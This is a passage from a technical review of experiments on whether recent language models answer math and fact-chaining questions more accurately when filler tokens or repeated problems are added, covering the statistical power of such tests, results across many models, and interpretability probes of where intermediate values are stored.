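The prompts may have been a problem too. Lanham and colleagues put the dots right after an invitation to think step by step, and the prompt they describe contains no solved examples to show that an answer should follow the dots. Long rows of identical tokens might also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses only three dots in a related test, citing a finding by Zaman and Srivastava that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements. That test checks whether a model's answer changes when dots replace its reasoning, so it gives only indirect evidence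 about accuracy.

Sachan's prompts did include solved examples, but the models had to produce the filler correctly as well as solve the problem. Neither set of reported results covers the combination that Brauer and colleagues later used, in which the prompt already contained the filler and included solved examples in the same format.

### How small a gain can a test detect?

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard test sets are too small to detect differences of the size that papers claim. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance, is larger on smaller test sets and can hide these differences.

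Suppose a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points

If a researcher compares two independent runs, one with filler and one without, the chance errors of both runs affect the difference:

√(1.58² + 1.58²) = 2.2 percentage points

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 4.4 points. If filler really adds 3 points, the test will detect that gain only about 27 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 4,400 questions in each run.

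Researchers can measure the effect of filler much more precisely by giving the model the same questions with and without filler and comparing the results question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this whenever it is practical. Some questions are easy for the model and others are hard, with or without filler. This variation adds noise to both scores in an unpaired analysis, but most of it cancels out in a paired one.

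For right-or-wrong answers, only the questions on which the result changes matter. Let *b* be the share that filler changes from wrong to right, *c* the share that it changes from right to wrong, and *n* the number of questions. Then:

uplift = *b* − *c*

standard error = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

Suppose filler corrects 80 of 1,000 answers and spoils 50. The uplift is 3 points and the standard error is 1.1 points, so the gain is significant. McNemar's test, which Sachan used for GPT-4, relies on the same idea. If filler had no effect, each of the 130 changed answers would be equally likely to have been corrected or spoiled. We would expect about 65 corrections, give or take 6, so 80 would be unusual.

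How much pairing helps depends on how often the two conditions give the same result. The table shows this for 1,000 questions and a true gain of 3 points.

| Share of questions on which the result changes | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as with independent results at 50% accuracy | 2.2 | 27% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 48% |
| 13%, as in the example | 1.1 | 75% |

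The middle row matches a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which found across many benchmarks and pairs of models that the paired difference usually varies about as much as a single model's score. One model's answers with and without filler will probably agree more often than the answers of two different models, which would make the standard error smaller. For a case that corresponds to changed results on about 11 percent of questions, Miller calculates that about 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time.

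A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise, which pairing can't remove. Wang illustrates both methods with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

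In a later test, Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to answer 1,500 questions that required adding two facts, and counting filler changed 135 answers from wrong to right. The net gain was small, but McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of about 0.0005. If filler made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tests.

The null results of 2023 therefore make large gains on the tested tasks unlikely, but they don't rule out gains of a few points. Still, the choice of tasks explains Lanham and colleagues' result better than small samples do. If dots had added 3 points on every benchmark, chance might have hidden the gain on some, but probably not on all eight.

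### What Pfau and colleagues concluded in 2024

Pfau and colleagues built their experiments on the 2023 results. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that transformers could in principle, since small ones had learned to use dots on 3SUM.

They also warned against extrapolating the null results to larger models. The tests couldn't show whether larger models might benefit from filler, and it was unclear whether filler could help on the tasks tested. The second uncertainty also weakens their claim that the models of the time were unlikely to benefit, because a model might have gained on a more suitable task. Their summary of the 2023 tests mentions Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 but omits GPT-4's gain on GSM8K, the only result that suggested filler could help.

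Later models overturned the general claim that language models gain nothing from filler without special training, beginning with tests published in December 2025.

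## Do present language models gain from filler text?

Many recent language models answer more questions correctly with filler text, but the gain varies a lot by task and model. One model gained about 30 percentage points on small systems of equations, while several others gained nothing on mental arithmetic. Four studies published between December 2025 and July 2026 measured these effects, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Later models may behave differently.

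### Competition problems and generated arithmetic

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 17 models with filler on two sets of math problems. One set consists of computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The sign // means division rounded down to a whole number. The answer is 2034. A model can work out 77 − (−56) = 133 at any time, but it must do the other steps in order, because it needs −805 to get −27, −27 to get 1836, and 1836 to get −1901.

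The other set contains 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from MATHCOUNTS, a competition for American middle-school students. In one problem, police handcuff the eight tentacles of an octopus in pairs, and the model has to count the possible pairings. Greenblatt avoided several better-known collections because Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 percent of their problems without written reasoning and did equally well on easy and hard ones, a pattern that suggests it had memorized answers. On the 907 problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell as difficulty rose, which is what should happen if it is solving them rather than recalling answers.

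Each prompt contained ten solved examples, an instruction to answer with just a number, and a note that filler would follow the problem. The filler was usually a count from 1 to a chosen number. With counting to 300, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 45.2 to 51.0 percent, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million tests. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well. On the arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 percent.

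Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding filler. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for nine of the models. For competition problems, the filler was counting to 300, and the repeated prompt contained five copies of the problem. For arithmetic, the filler was counting to 100, and the repeated prompt contained ten copies.

| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
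|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

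Filler gave no clear gain on either set for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 or any of the three versions of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. A gain as large as Opus 4.5's would have been obvious in tests of this size. Sachan measured a gain of about 10 points for GPT-4 in 2023, but used different problems (GSM8K) and had the model write the filler itself.

The smallest gains in the table are uncertain. Greenblatt compared filler with no filler 34 times (17 models on two sets), so one or two comparisons would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance alone. The competition gains for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2 only just pass it, with *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.049. However, Greenblatt chose the amounts of filler from detailed tests on Anthropic's models, so other companies' models might have gained more with a different amount.

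A small amount of filler can give most of the gain, and very long filler often lowers accuracy. On the competition problems, counting to 30 gave Opus 4.5 almost two thirds of the gain it got from counting to 300. Opus 4 gained 7.0 points with counting to 300 but only 3.6 with counting to 3,000, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 15.8 to 11.0 percent with counting to 1,000.

### Why repeating the problem can work better

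A repeated problem isn't strictly filler, but it adds no new information, so the source of the improvement is just as puzzling. It has an advantage over filler because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first, so the model can interpret each number or phrase in light of the full question.

One extra copy of the problem raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy from 46.2 to 55.1 percent. Five copies raised it to 59.9 percent, and accuracy stayed near that level with up to 40. For the strongest Anthropic models, repeats and filler helped by similar amounts. Weaker models often gained more from repeats than from filler. With repeats, Qwen3-235B gained a clearly significant 4.2 points on the competition problems, while its 1.1-point gain from filler could easily be chance. On arithmetic, GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repeats and 1.2 from filler.

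A gain from repeating the problem doesn't show that a model can use filler, because a repeat supplies the problem's words again at the extra positions. With filler, the model has to bring the relevant information to those positions itself.

### Chains of facts

Both of Greenblatt's math sets involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. A follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), tested questions in which the model must recall one fact to find the next. One two-step question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. One three-step question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

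Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Counting to 300 produced these changes:

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

These gains are larger than the same models' gains on competition problems, except for Opus 4's small gain on three-step questions. Most of the questions require little arithmetic, so filler evidently helps with more than calculation. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions, even with filler or repeats, whichever worked better for that model.

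The choice of facts also affects the scores. When Greenblatt limited the two-step questions to facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent. Accuracy therefore reflects both what a model knows and how well it combines facts.

Individual questions can also give a misleading impression. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered lead in 20 percent of attempts without filler and 80 percent with it. Across a larger set of similar questions, its accuracy with filler was only 36 percent. On easier questions that required only the sum of two facts, it had much less room to improve, and filler raised its accuracy from 86.7 to 89.0 percent.

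### Open models on tasks with known steps

The largest uplift that the four studies measured reliably came from DeepSeek V3, a model that had gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic. Brauer and colleagues tested it, along with the open models Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, on four kinds of questions whose intermediate results are easy to identify:

- The sum of one fact and a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.
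- The sum of two atomic numbers.
- A particular letter in the name of a capital city or an element, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- A small system of equations.

In a typical system, one line gives *bec* = 50, another defines *cad* as 2*bec* − 21, and the question asks for 2*cad* − 29. The model has to calculate 100, 79, 158 and 129 in turn. The list also includes irrelevant variables, so the model has to pick out the ones it needs.

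Each prompt contained five solved examples in the same format as the question. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the filler used for each reported gain.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter in a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | Not reported |
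| System of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% | 31% → 46% |

Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations than DeepSeek V3, with smaller constants and only doubling instead of a mix of doubling and tripling. Brauer and colleagues simplified the equations for Kimi K2 because its accuracy on the original version was too low to measure a gain well. Its score of 18.4 percent therefore can't be compared directly with DeepSeek V3's 31.1 percent.

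The figures for Kimi K2.5 compare the baseline with the best-performing filler. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate a gain, but with 1,000 questions per condition the exaggeration should be a point or two at most. On the equations, DeepSeek V3 gained significantly with every length of filler tried, so that gain doesn't depend on picking the best length.

Brauer and colleagues wrote the questions that add a number to one fact using only facts that the model could reliably recall when asked about them alone. DeepSeek V3's errors on these questions therefore came mostly from failing to recall and add in one go, not from missing knowledge. Its net gain was much smaller on questions that add two facts, which is harder to explain because looking up two atomic numbers seems well suited to parallel work. When the model got these two-fact questions wrong, it had often retrieved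 both numbers but failed to add them.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. Brauer and colleagues suppressed that reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section into the model's reply, and the model still gained from filler. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained little. Its accuracy rose from 43 to 47 percent on letters but did not improve consistently on addition.

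### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models under one prompt format. They gave 13 models 1,000 arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's and 1,000 multiplication problems with two four-digit numbers, and included ten solved examples in each prompt. The filler for this comparison was counting from 1 to 100.

Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on the arithmetic, close to the 11.9 points Greenblatt measured on a different set of expressions. In both studies, counting did not help Qwen3-235B on this task. Neither result, then, is probably due to one researcher's code or choice of problems.

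Several models gained on only one of the two tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication, Llama 4 Maverick gained 5.7, and GLM-4.7 gained 4.3, but none of them clearly improved on the arithmetic expressions. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but only 1.0 on multiplication, where it had little room to improve because it already solved 96 percent of the problems without filler. GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did not gain significantly on either task.

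A small gain in accuracy can be substantial when accuracy is already high. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on multiplication rose from 92.0 to 95.1 percent, which eliminated nearly 40 percent of its errors. The same 3.1-point gain from 50 percent would have eliminated only about 6 percent of them.

#### Which filler works

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler on a few models. For Opus 4.5, almost every kind helped and none reduced accuracy, but the best choice depended on the task. For example, random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. Counting gave this model its largest gains.

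For Qwen3-235B, the task mattered more. None of the 17 kinds of filler improved its arithmetic, which was very inaccurate to begin with, but all of them improved its accuracy at counting the variables in a short piece of code. On multiplication, only some helped. A test with counting alone would therefore have missed some of what the model could do.

Qwen3.5-397B was far more sensitive to the choice of filler. In one set of multiplication tests, its accuracy was 90.6 percent without filler. A row of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but animal names reduced it to zero. The animal names led the model to abandon the short answer format and produce very long outputs, which the test did not count as correct, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model became worse at multiplication.

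Brauer and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind. On one-fact sums, dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 by similar amounts. With scrambled numbers or letters, its accuracy was about 10 points lower than with those fillers, but still higher than with no filler. An orderly sequence may work better because it is less distracting, but the comparison doesn't show which feature of the scrambled text interferes with the answer.

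#### How many examples the prompt contains

Several kinds of filler, including random numbers and the digits of pi, made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. With ten examples, those same kinds helped, and some that had worked best without examples became harmful.

The table gives the average change for 100 filler tokens over all 17 kinds, and how widely the kinds differed from one another.

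| Solved examples in the prompt | Average change (points) | Standard deviation across kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 |

Two examples removed most of the variation between kinds of filler. Adding more examples did not increase the benefit, and with twenty the average gain from filler had almost disappeared. Without examples, filler probably affects results partly by changing how well the model follows the format.

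Repeating the problem can make up for missing examples too. On Greenblatt's questions about the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 was 64.7 percent accurate with neither examples nor repeats. Five copies of the question raised this to 84.7 percent, and adding ten examples raised it only one point further. A large gain measured without examples may therefore include improvements that a better prompt would have produced anyway.

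### When discarded answers distort the result

The largest gain in Baherwani and colleagues' comparison is probably misleading. Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 61.7 to 91.7 percent with filler, but the researchers had discarded every answer that came after visible reasoning. Models tend to write out their reasoning on harder problems, so discarding those answers can make a model look more accurate than it is.

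Suppose a test contains 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones. Without written reasoning, the model solves 90 percent of the easy problems and 20 percent of the hard ones, so its true accuracy is 55 percent. Suppose it then writes out reasoning on half of the easy problems and 90 percent of the hard ones. If a researcher discards those answers, 250 easy and 50 hard problems remain. The model solves 225 of the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones, so its measured accuracy is 78 percent. The apparent gain of 23 points comes entirely from discarding more hard problems than easy ones.

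For most models, Baherwani and colleagues prevented written reasoning by starting the model's reply with "Answer:". The programming interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not allow this. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to generate counting filler, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90 percent of outputs.

Judging by the published standard errors, about 80 answers remained at 91.7 percent accuracy (standard error 3.1 points), and about 410 remained for the baseline (2.4 points). The 30-point gain therefore compares subsets of the 1,000 problems that differ in size and probably in difficulty. In another configuration, where Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in 68 percent of its outputs, more answers remained and accuracy was only 80.8 percent.

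The researchers tested Opus 4.5 both ways, and the results show how large the distortion can be. When the model was free to write out its reasoning, it did so in 61 percent of outputs, and the remaining answers were 67.4 percent accurate. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", accuracy was 57.0 percent. Discarding the outputs with written reasoning would have nearly doubled the apparent gain over the 45.8 percent baseline, from about 11 points to about 22.

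Opus 4.6's gain of 7.1 points on multiplication looks more reliable, because its standard errors match a test in which nearly all of the 1,000 answers remained. GPT-5.2's gain of 3.0 points on arithmetic is less convincing, because its standard errors imply that only about half of the answers with filler remained. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 percent on arithmetic without filler, so it could hardly improve. GPT-5.2 scored 23.2 percent on the same problems, and without control over the start of the reply, it is hard to be sure that GPT-5.5 reached its score without reasoning.

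#### Gemini 3 Pro's fall on arithmetic

Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 53.2 to 31.8 percent in Greenblatt's arithmetic test may be due to a different way of handling unwanted reasoning. Users can't switch off this model's reasoning, so in the fact-chaining tests Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Gemini models returned reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler or repeats.

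If the arithmetic test followed the same rule, filler could have lowered the score without making the model worse at arithmetic. If accuracy stayed at 53.2 percent on the responses without reasoning, rejecting a further 40 percent of responses would reduce the overall score to about 32 percent. Greenblatt doesn't report how many arithmetic responses were rejected, so this explanation is only plausible. But it fits the other results, since repeats raised the same model's arithmetic score by 15 points and filler helped it on competition problems and chains of facts.

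There is also a risk in the other direction, because Greenblatt accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many companies. If OpenRouter sometimes failed to pass on the model's reasoning, some answers that looked immediate in fact came after reasoning. Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

#### Filler that the model writes itself

Models that generate their own filler can also fail to follow the instructions. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write filler before solving systems of equations, and it used the right format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In most of the others, it skipped the dots and answered immediately. Among correctly formatted attempts, accuracy was 28.7 percent without filler, 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with counting.

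The exclusions could have affected these figures, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gain. When the researchers inserted the filler themselves, which required no such filtering, Kimi K2.5's accuracy on the same task rose by a similar amount. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 gained 10.2 points when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly, compared with 8.9 points when the word was already in the prompt.

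### Why the same model can gain in one test and not in another

Some of the differences between the studies have fairly clear causes, while others are still uncertain. The table compares results for the same model.

| Model | Larger gain | Smaller gain or loss | What may explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | +29.9 on equations (Brauer and colleagues) | +1.3 on arithmetic (Greenblatt) | Task |
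| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 on arithmetic (Baherwani and colleagues) | +1.0 on multiplication (Baherwani and colleagues) | Baseline of 96% on multiplication |
| GPT-5.2 | +8.3 on arithmetic with repeats (Greenblatt) | +1.2 on arithmetic with filler (Greenblatt) | Repeats supply the problem again |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.5 on multiplication with Fibonacci numbers (Baherwani and colleagues) | −90.6 with animal names (Baherwani and colleagues) | Broken answer format |
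| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 on competition problems, counting to 300 (Greenblatt) | +3.6, counting to 3,000 (Greenblatt) | Filler too long |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +14 on two-step facts (Greenblatt) | −21.4 on arithmetic (Greenblatt) | Possibly rejected answers |

The contrast for DeepSeek V3 is the most interesting because both tasks require several calculations in a row. One study's prompts had five examples and the other's had ten. But the details of the filler probably don't explain a gap of nearly 30 points, since DeepSeek V3's gain on equations appeared at every length of filler, and dots and counting helped it about equally on one-fact sums.

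One possible reason is that the equations have simpler steps, which only require doubling or tripling a number and then adding or subtracting another. The generated arithmetic often includes products of two-digit numbers in the middle of a chain, and each product may take many layers to compute. Filler adds no layers, so the model could run out of layers before it finishes. None of the four studies tested this explanation.

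Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help. A result from Qwen3.5-397B supports this: in one set of tests, it answered less than 1 percent of the arithmetic problems correctly, and filler didn't help. But low accuracy doesn't always prevent a gain. Kimi K2 started at 18.4 percent on equations and nearly doubled its score, while Kimi K2.5 started at 23.4 percent on arithmetic and gained nothing. A model's accuracy without filler therefore can't show whether it is close to solving the problems it misses.

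### Is there a capability threshold?

Greenblatt interprets the results on competition problems as showing a fairly sharp capability threshold, below which models gain nothing from repeating the problem and above which they all gain roughly the same amount. Greenblatt describes the improvement from filler as more gradual, eventually reaching the same size.

To compare gains across models of different strength, Greenblatt converted accuracy into a time horizon, which is the length of problem that a model solves half the time. Opus 4.5 estimated how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective high-school competition. On this scale, repeats lengthened the time horizon of models above the threshold by about 0.4 doublings:

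2^0.4 ≈ 1.3

A model that could solve three-minute problems half the time would therefore manage problems of about four minutes.

The individual results don't fit a threshold based on accuracy very well. Opus 3 and GPT-4o both solved 19.2 percent of the problems without repeats, but with repeats Opus 3 gained 2.7 points and GPT-4o gained nothing. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both started at 20.9 percent, but Sonnet 3.5 gained 5.2 points while GPT-5.1's score fell slightly. Greenblatt acknowledges that the threshold is only correlated with accuracy and isn't a fixed level of it. But without some other measure of capability, we can't predict which side of the threshold a new model will be on.

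How much a model gains from repeats may depend as much on which company trained it as on its general ability. Among models that scored between 19 and 24 percent without repeats, Anthropic's four gained between 2.7 and 5.2 points, while OpenAI's three gained at most 2.2. Differences in architecture or training data could produce this pattern even if the models were equally capable.

The time-horizon scale has its own weaknesses. The difficulty estimates come from Opus 4.5, which is also one of the models tested. Greenblatt left GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 out of this analysis because the set had too few problems short enough to measure them. These are among the weakest models, so the scale has little data in the range where a threshold should be easiest to see.

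Results on other tasks are also evidence against a single threshold for each model. DeepSeek V3's results on generated arithmetic would put it below such a threshold, but it gained more on systems of equations than any other model did on any reliably measured task. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on arithmetic but gained from every kind of filler when counting variables. Any threshold probably depends on the combination of model and task.

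It is also unclear when models first became able to use filler. Greenblatt dates the effect to Opus 3, but the results for that model and for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 come only from repeats. Among the Anthropic models that Greenblatt tested with filler, the three Haiku versions gained less than one point on competition problems, while the Sonnet and Opus models gained between 2.9 and 7.0 points. Without extra text, Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than Sonnet 3.5, yet it gained much less from repeats. This might mean that a model's size matters more than its accuracy, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes.

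## Is the gain extra computation or an effect of the prompt?

DeepSeek V3 uses filler for extra computation on simple sums and small systems of equations. The filler dots hold intermediate results for each question, and replacing those results changes the answer. Extra computation doesn't explain every gain, because Qwen3-235B still gained from filler on multiplication when the filler had no access to the question.

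### What the two explanations predict

If the gain comes from extra computation, the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. For example, the activations at some dots might encode the atomic number of tungsten, which the model can then use at the answer position.

If the gain is an effect of the prompt, filler changes the model's behavior in the same way for every question. An instruction that describes the filler might make the model more careful, or a row of numbers might make it more likely to reply with a bare number. The extra tokens also shift the positions of later tokens and spread attention across more of them. A commenter on *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* suggested that strange-looking text might cause GPT-4 to route a hard question to a more capable part of its network.

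The two explanations predict different results in four tests:

| Test | If filler provides extra computation | If filler has a general effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe filler in the prompt but leave it out | No gain | A gain, if the description causes it |
| Put the filler before the question | No gain | A gain is possible |
| Block the filler from attending to the question | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
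| Copy in the filler's stored contents from another question | The answer moves toward the other question's answer | The answer hardly changes |

Both effects can occur in the same model, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

### Changing the wording and the placement

Greenblatt's prompts told the model that filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader asked whether this description, and not the filler, might explain the gain. Greenblatt then gave Opus 4.5 the competition problems with several versions of the prompt:

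| Description in the prompt | Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.2% |
| Extra space to process the problem | None | 45.8% |
| Extra space to process the problem | Counting to 300 | 51.1% |
| "Distractor tokens" | Counting to 300 | 51.1% |
| None | Counting to 300 | 50.4% |

Mentioning filler in the prompt without providing it raised the score by only 0.6 points, or about five of the 907 problems. When filler was provided, the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The gain therefore came from the filler tokens rather than the prompt's description of them.

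Baherwani and colleagues found the same for Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, accuracy rose by 8.9 points when the prompt mentioned the filler and by 9.0 points when it didn't. On generated arithmetic, the gains were 6.7 points with the mention and 5.9 without it.

They also tried putting the pauses before the question. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on multiplication and fell by 1.6 points on arithmetic, and both changes are smaller than their standard errors of about 2 points. This agrees with what Brauer and colleagues found on their tasks. A reader on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that this result is expected if the gain comes from extra computation, because the model can't use the question when processing filler that comes before it.

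The placement result also makes it less likely that filler helps just by spreading attention more thinly. The answer position can attend to filler on either side of the question, so filler should draw some attention away from the rest of the prompt in both cases. But only filler after the question separates the question from the answer, and the placement result can't rule out that this separation itself helps.

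If the gain came only from extra positions, every kind of filler should help about equally. Baherwani and colleagues found nearly equal gains in some of their tests on Qwen3-235B. At one filler length, with ten solved examples in the prompt, all 17 kinds of filler raised the model's multiplication accuracy, by an average of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without examples, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered it.

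Filler can change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to computing the answer. Animal names caused Qwen3.5-397B to abandon the short answer format, even when they made up only a quarter of the filler.

### Tracing attention through the filler

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to find out what happens at the filler positions. They used versions of both models with weights compressed to 4 bits, after checking that these versions still gained from filler.

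At the answer position, DeepSeek V3 puts 70 to 90 percent of its attention on the system prompt and the solved examples, leaving roughly 20 percent for everything else. When the prompt contains filler dots, most of the question's share of that 20 percent moves to the dots.

The dots in turn give 5 to 12 percent of their attention to the question in the middle layers. In layer 40, the later dots also give 19 to 23 percent of their attention to earlier dots, so information can pass between dots.

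Attention weights alone aren't enough to tell whether the gain comes from extra computation or from an effect of the prompt. Added tokens will always receive some attention, and a weight doesn't show what information a dot provides or whether the answer depends on it.

### Reading numbers from the dots

The second method is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to vectors from intermediate layers. On questions that add two atomic numbers, the first number appeared mainly in the first few dots and the second further along. Their sum appeared in the last layers when the model answered correctly, but not otherwise.

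Without filler, the lens also showed the sum at the answer position when the model was right, but the two atomic numbers were weaker there and not clearly separated. The dots seem to give each number its own place before the model adds them.

The pattern doesn't appear to be an artifact of the method. Kimi K2 showed a similar pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 with counting and with longer rows of dots. When DeepSeek V3 was run at its original precision, the peaks for the first number and the sum stayed at the same positions, but the peak for the second number moved by four positions. The researchers also tried a Jacobian lens, which accounts for how a change in the vector would affect later layers. Each value was clearest at the same layer and position as with the logit lens.

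A general effect of the prompt wouldn't put the correct atomic numbers at particular dots. But the model could store them there without using them to produce its answer.

### Swapping the contents of the dots

The third method tests whether the model uses the information stored at the dots. At every layer, attention gives each token a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to the token, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model stores both vectors in the KV cache, and later positions can get information from the dots only through these vectors.

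Suppose one question asks for Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135), and another asks the same for Mozart (35 + 93 = 128). A transplant copies the stored vectors at the dots from the Mozart question (the donor) into the Kierkegaard question (the target), leaving the target's text unchanged. If the dots hold the same general cue for every question, the copy should make no difference. If they hold the age each question asks about, 42 or 35, the target's answer should move toward 128.

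Brauer and colleagues ran this test on 500 pairs of questions. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among DeepSeek V3's most probable tokens. The model gave the donor's answer outright in 13 percent of all cases, and in 22 percent of those where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The effect also occurred with counting filler, and it grew with filler length.

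One reason the model didn't switch to the donor's answer more often is that the answer position could still attend to the target's question in the prompt. The tokens between the dots and the answer may also have kept results from the target's question, because the model had processed the whole prompt before the swap.

Recalling a fact is a simple form of computation, so the researchers repeated the test on systems of equations, where the model has to calculate every intermediate value. In each of 409 pairs, the two questions required the same arithmetic on a variable whose value differed between them. The transplant moved the donor's answer from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. It changed the model's answer in 35 percent of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6 percent, so when it changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation without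 replacing its result with the donor's.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether they had identified the right dots with the logit lens. Each pair of questions shared one chemical element and differed in the other, so only one atomic number changed. They transplanted the whole row (50 dots, taking up 53 positions), only the dots where the lens had shown the changed number in more than 15 percent of examples, or only the remaining dots.

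| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Outright swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first number, transplanting twelve positions produced 93 percent of the effect of transplanting the whole row, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. If the transplants had just disturbed the model, the 41 should have had at least as much effect as the twelve. The result is hard to explain unless the model retrieves the numbers at particular dots and then uses them.

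### How the layout differs from written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues also examined whether filler works like a hidden chain of thought. On systems of equations, the intermediate values were spread over the dots but formed in the same order across the layers as without filler. This looks like a single pass with more positions, not like written reasoning.

The comparison is only visual and covers one task. Each picture also averages 500 examples, which could hide differences between them. If a value formed at an early dot in one example and a late dot in another, the average would show it spread along the row. Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the two ways of solving the equations use different algorithms.

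### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues found a case that extra computation on the question can't explain. They used attention masking, which stops chosen positions from taking information from other chosen positions, to find out what filler needs in order to help Qwen3-235B multiply two four-digit numbers.

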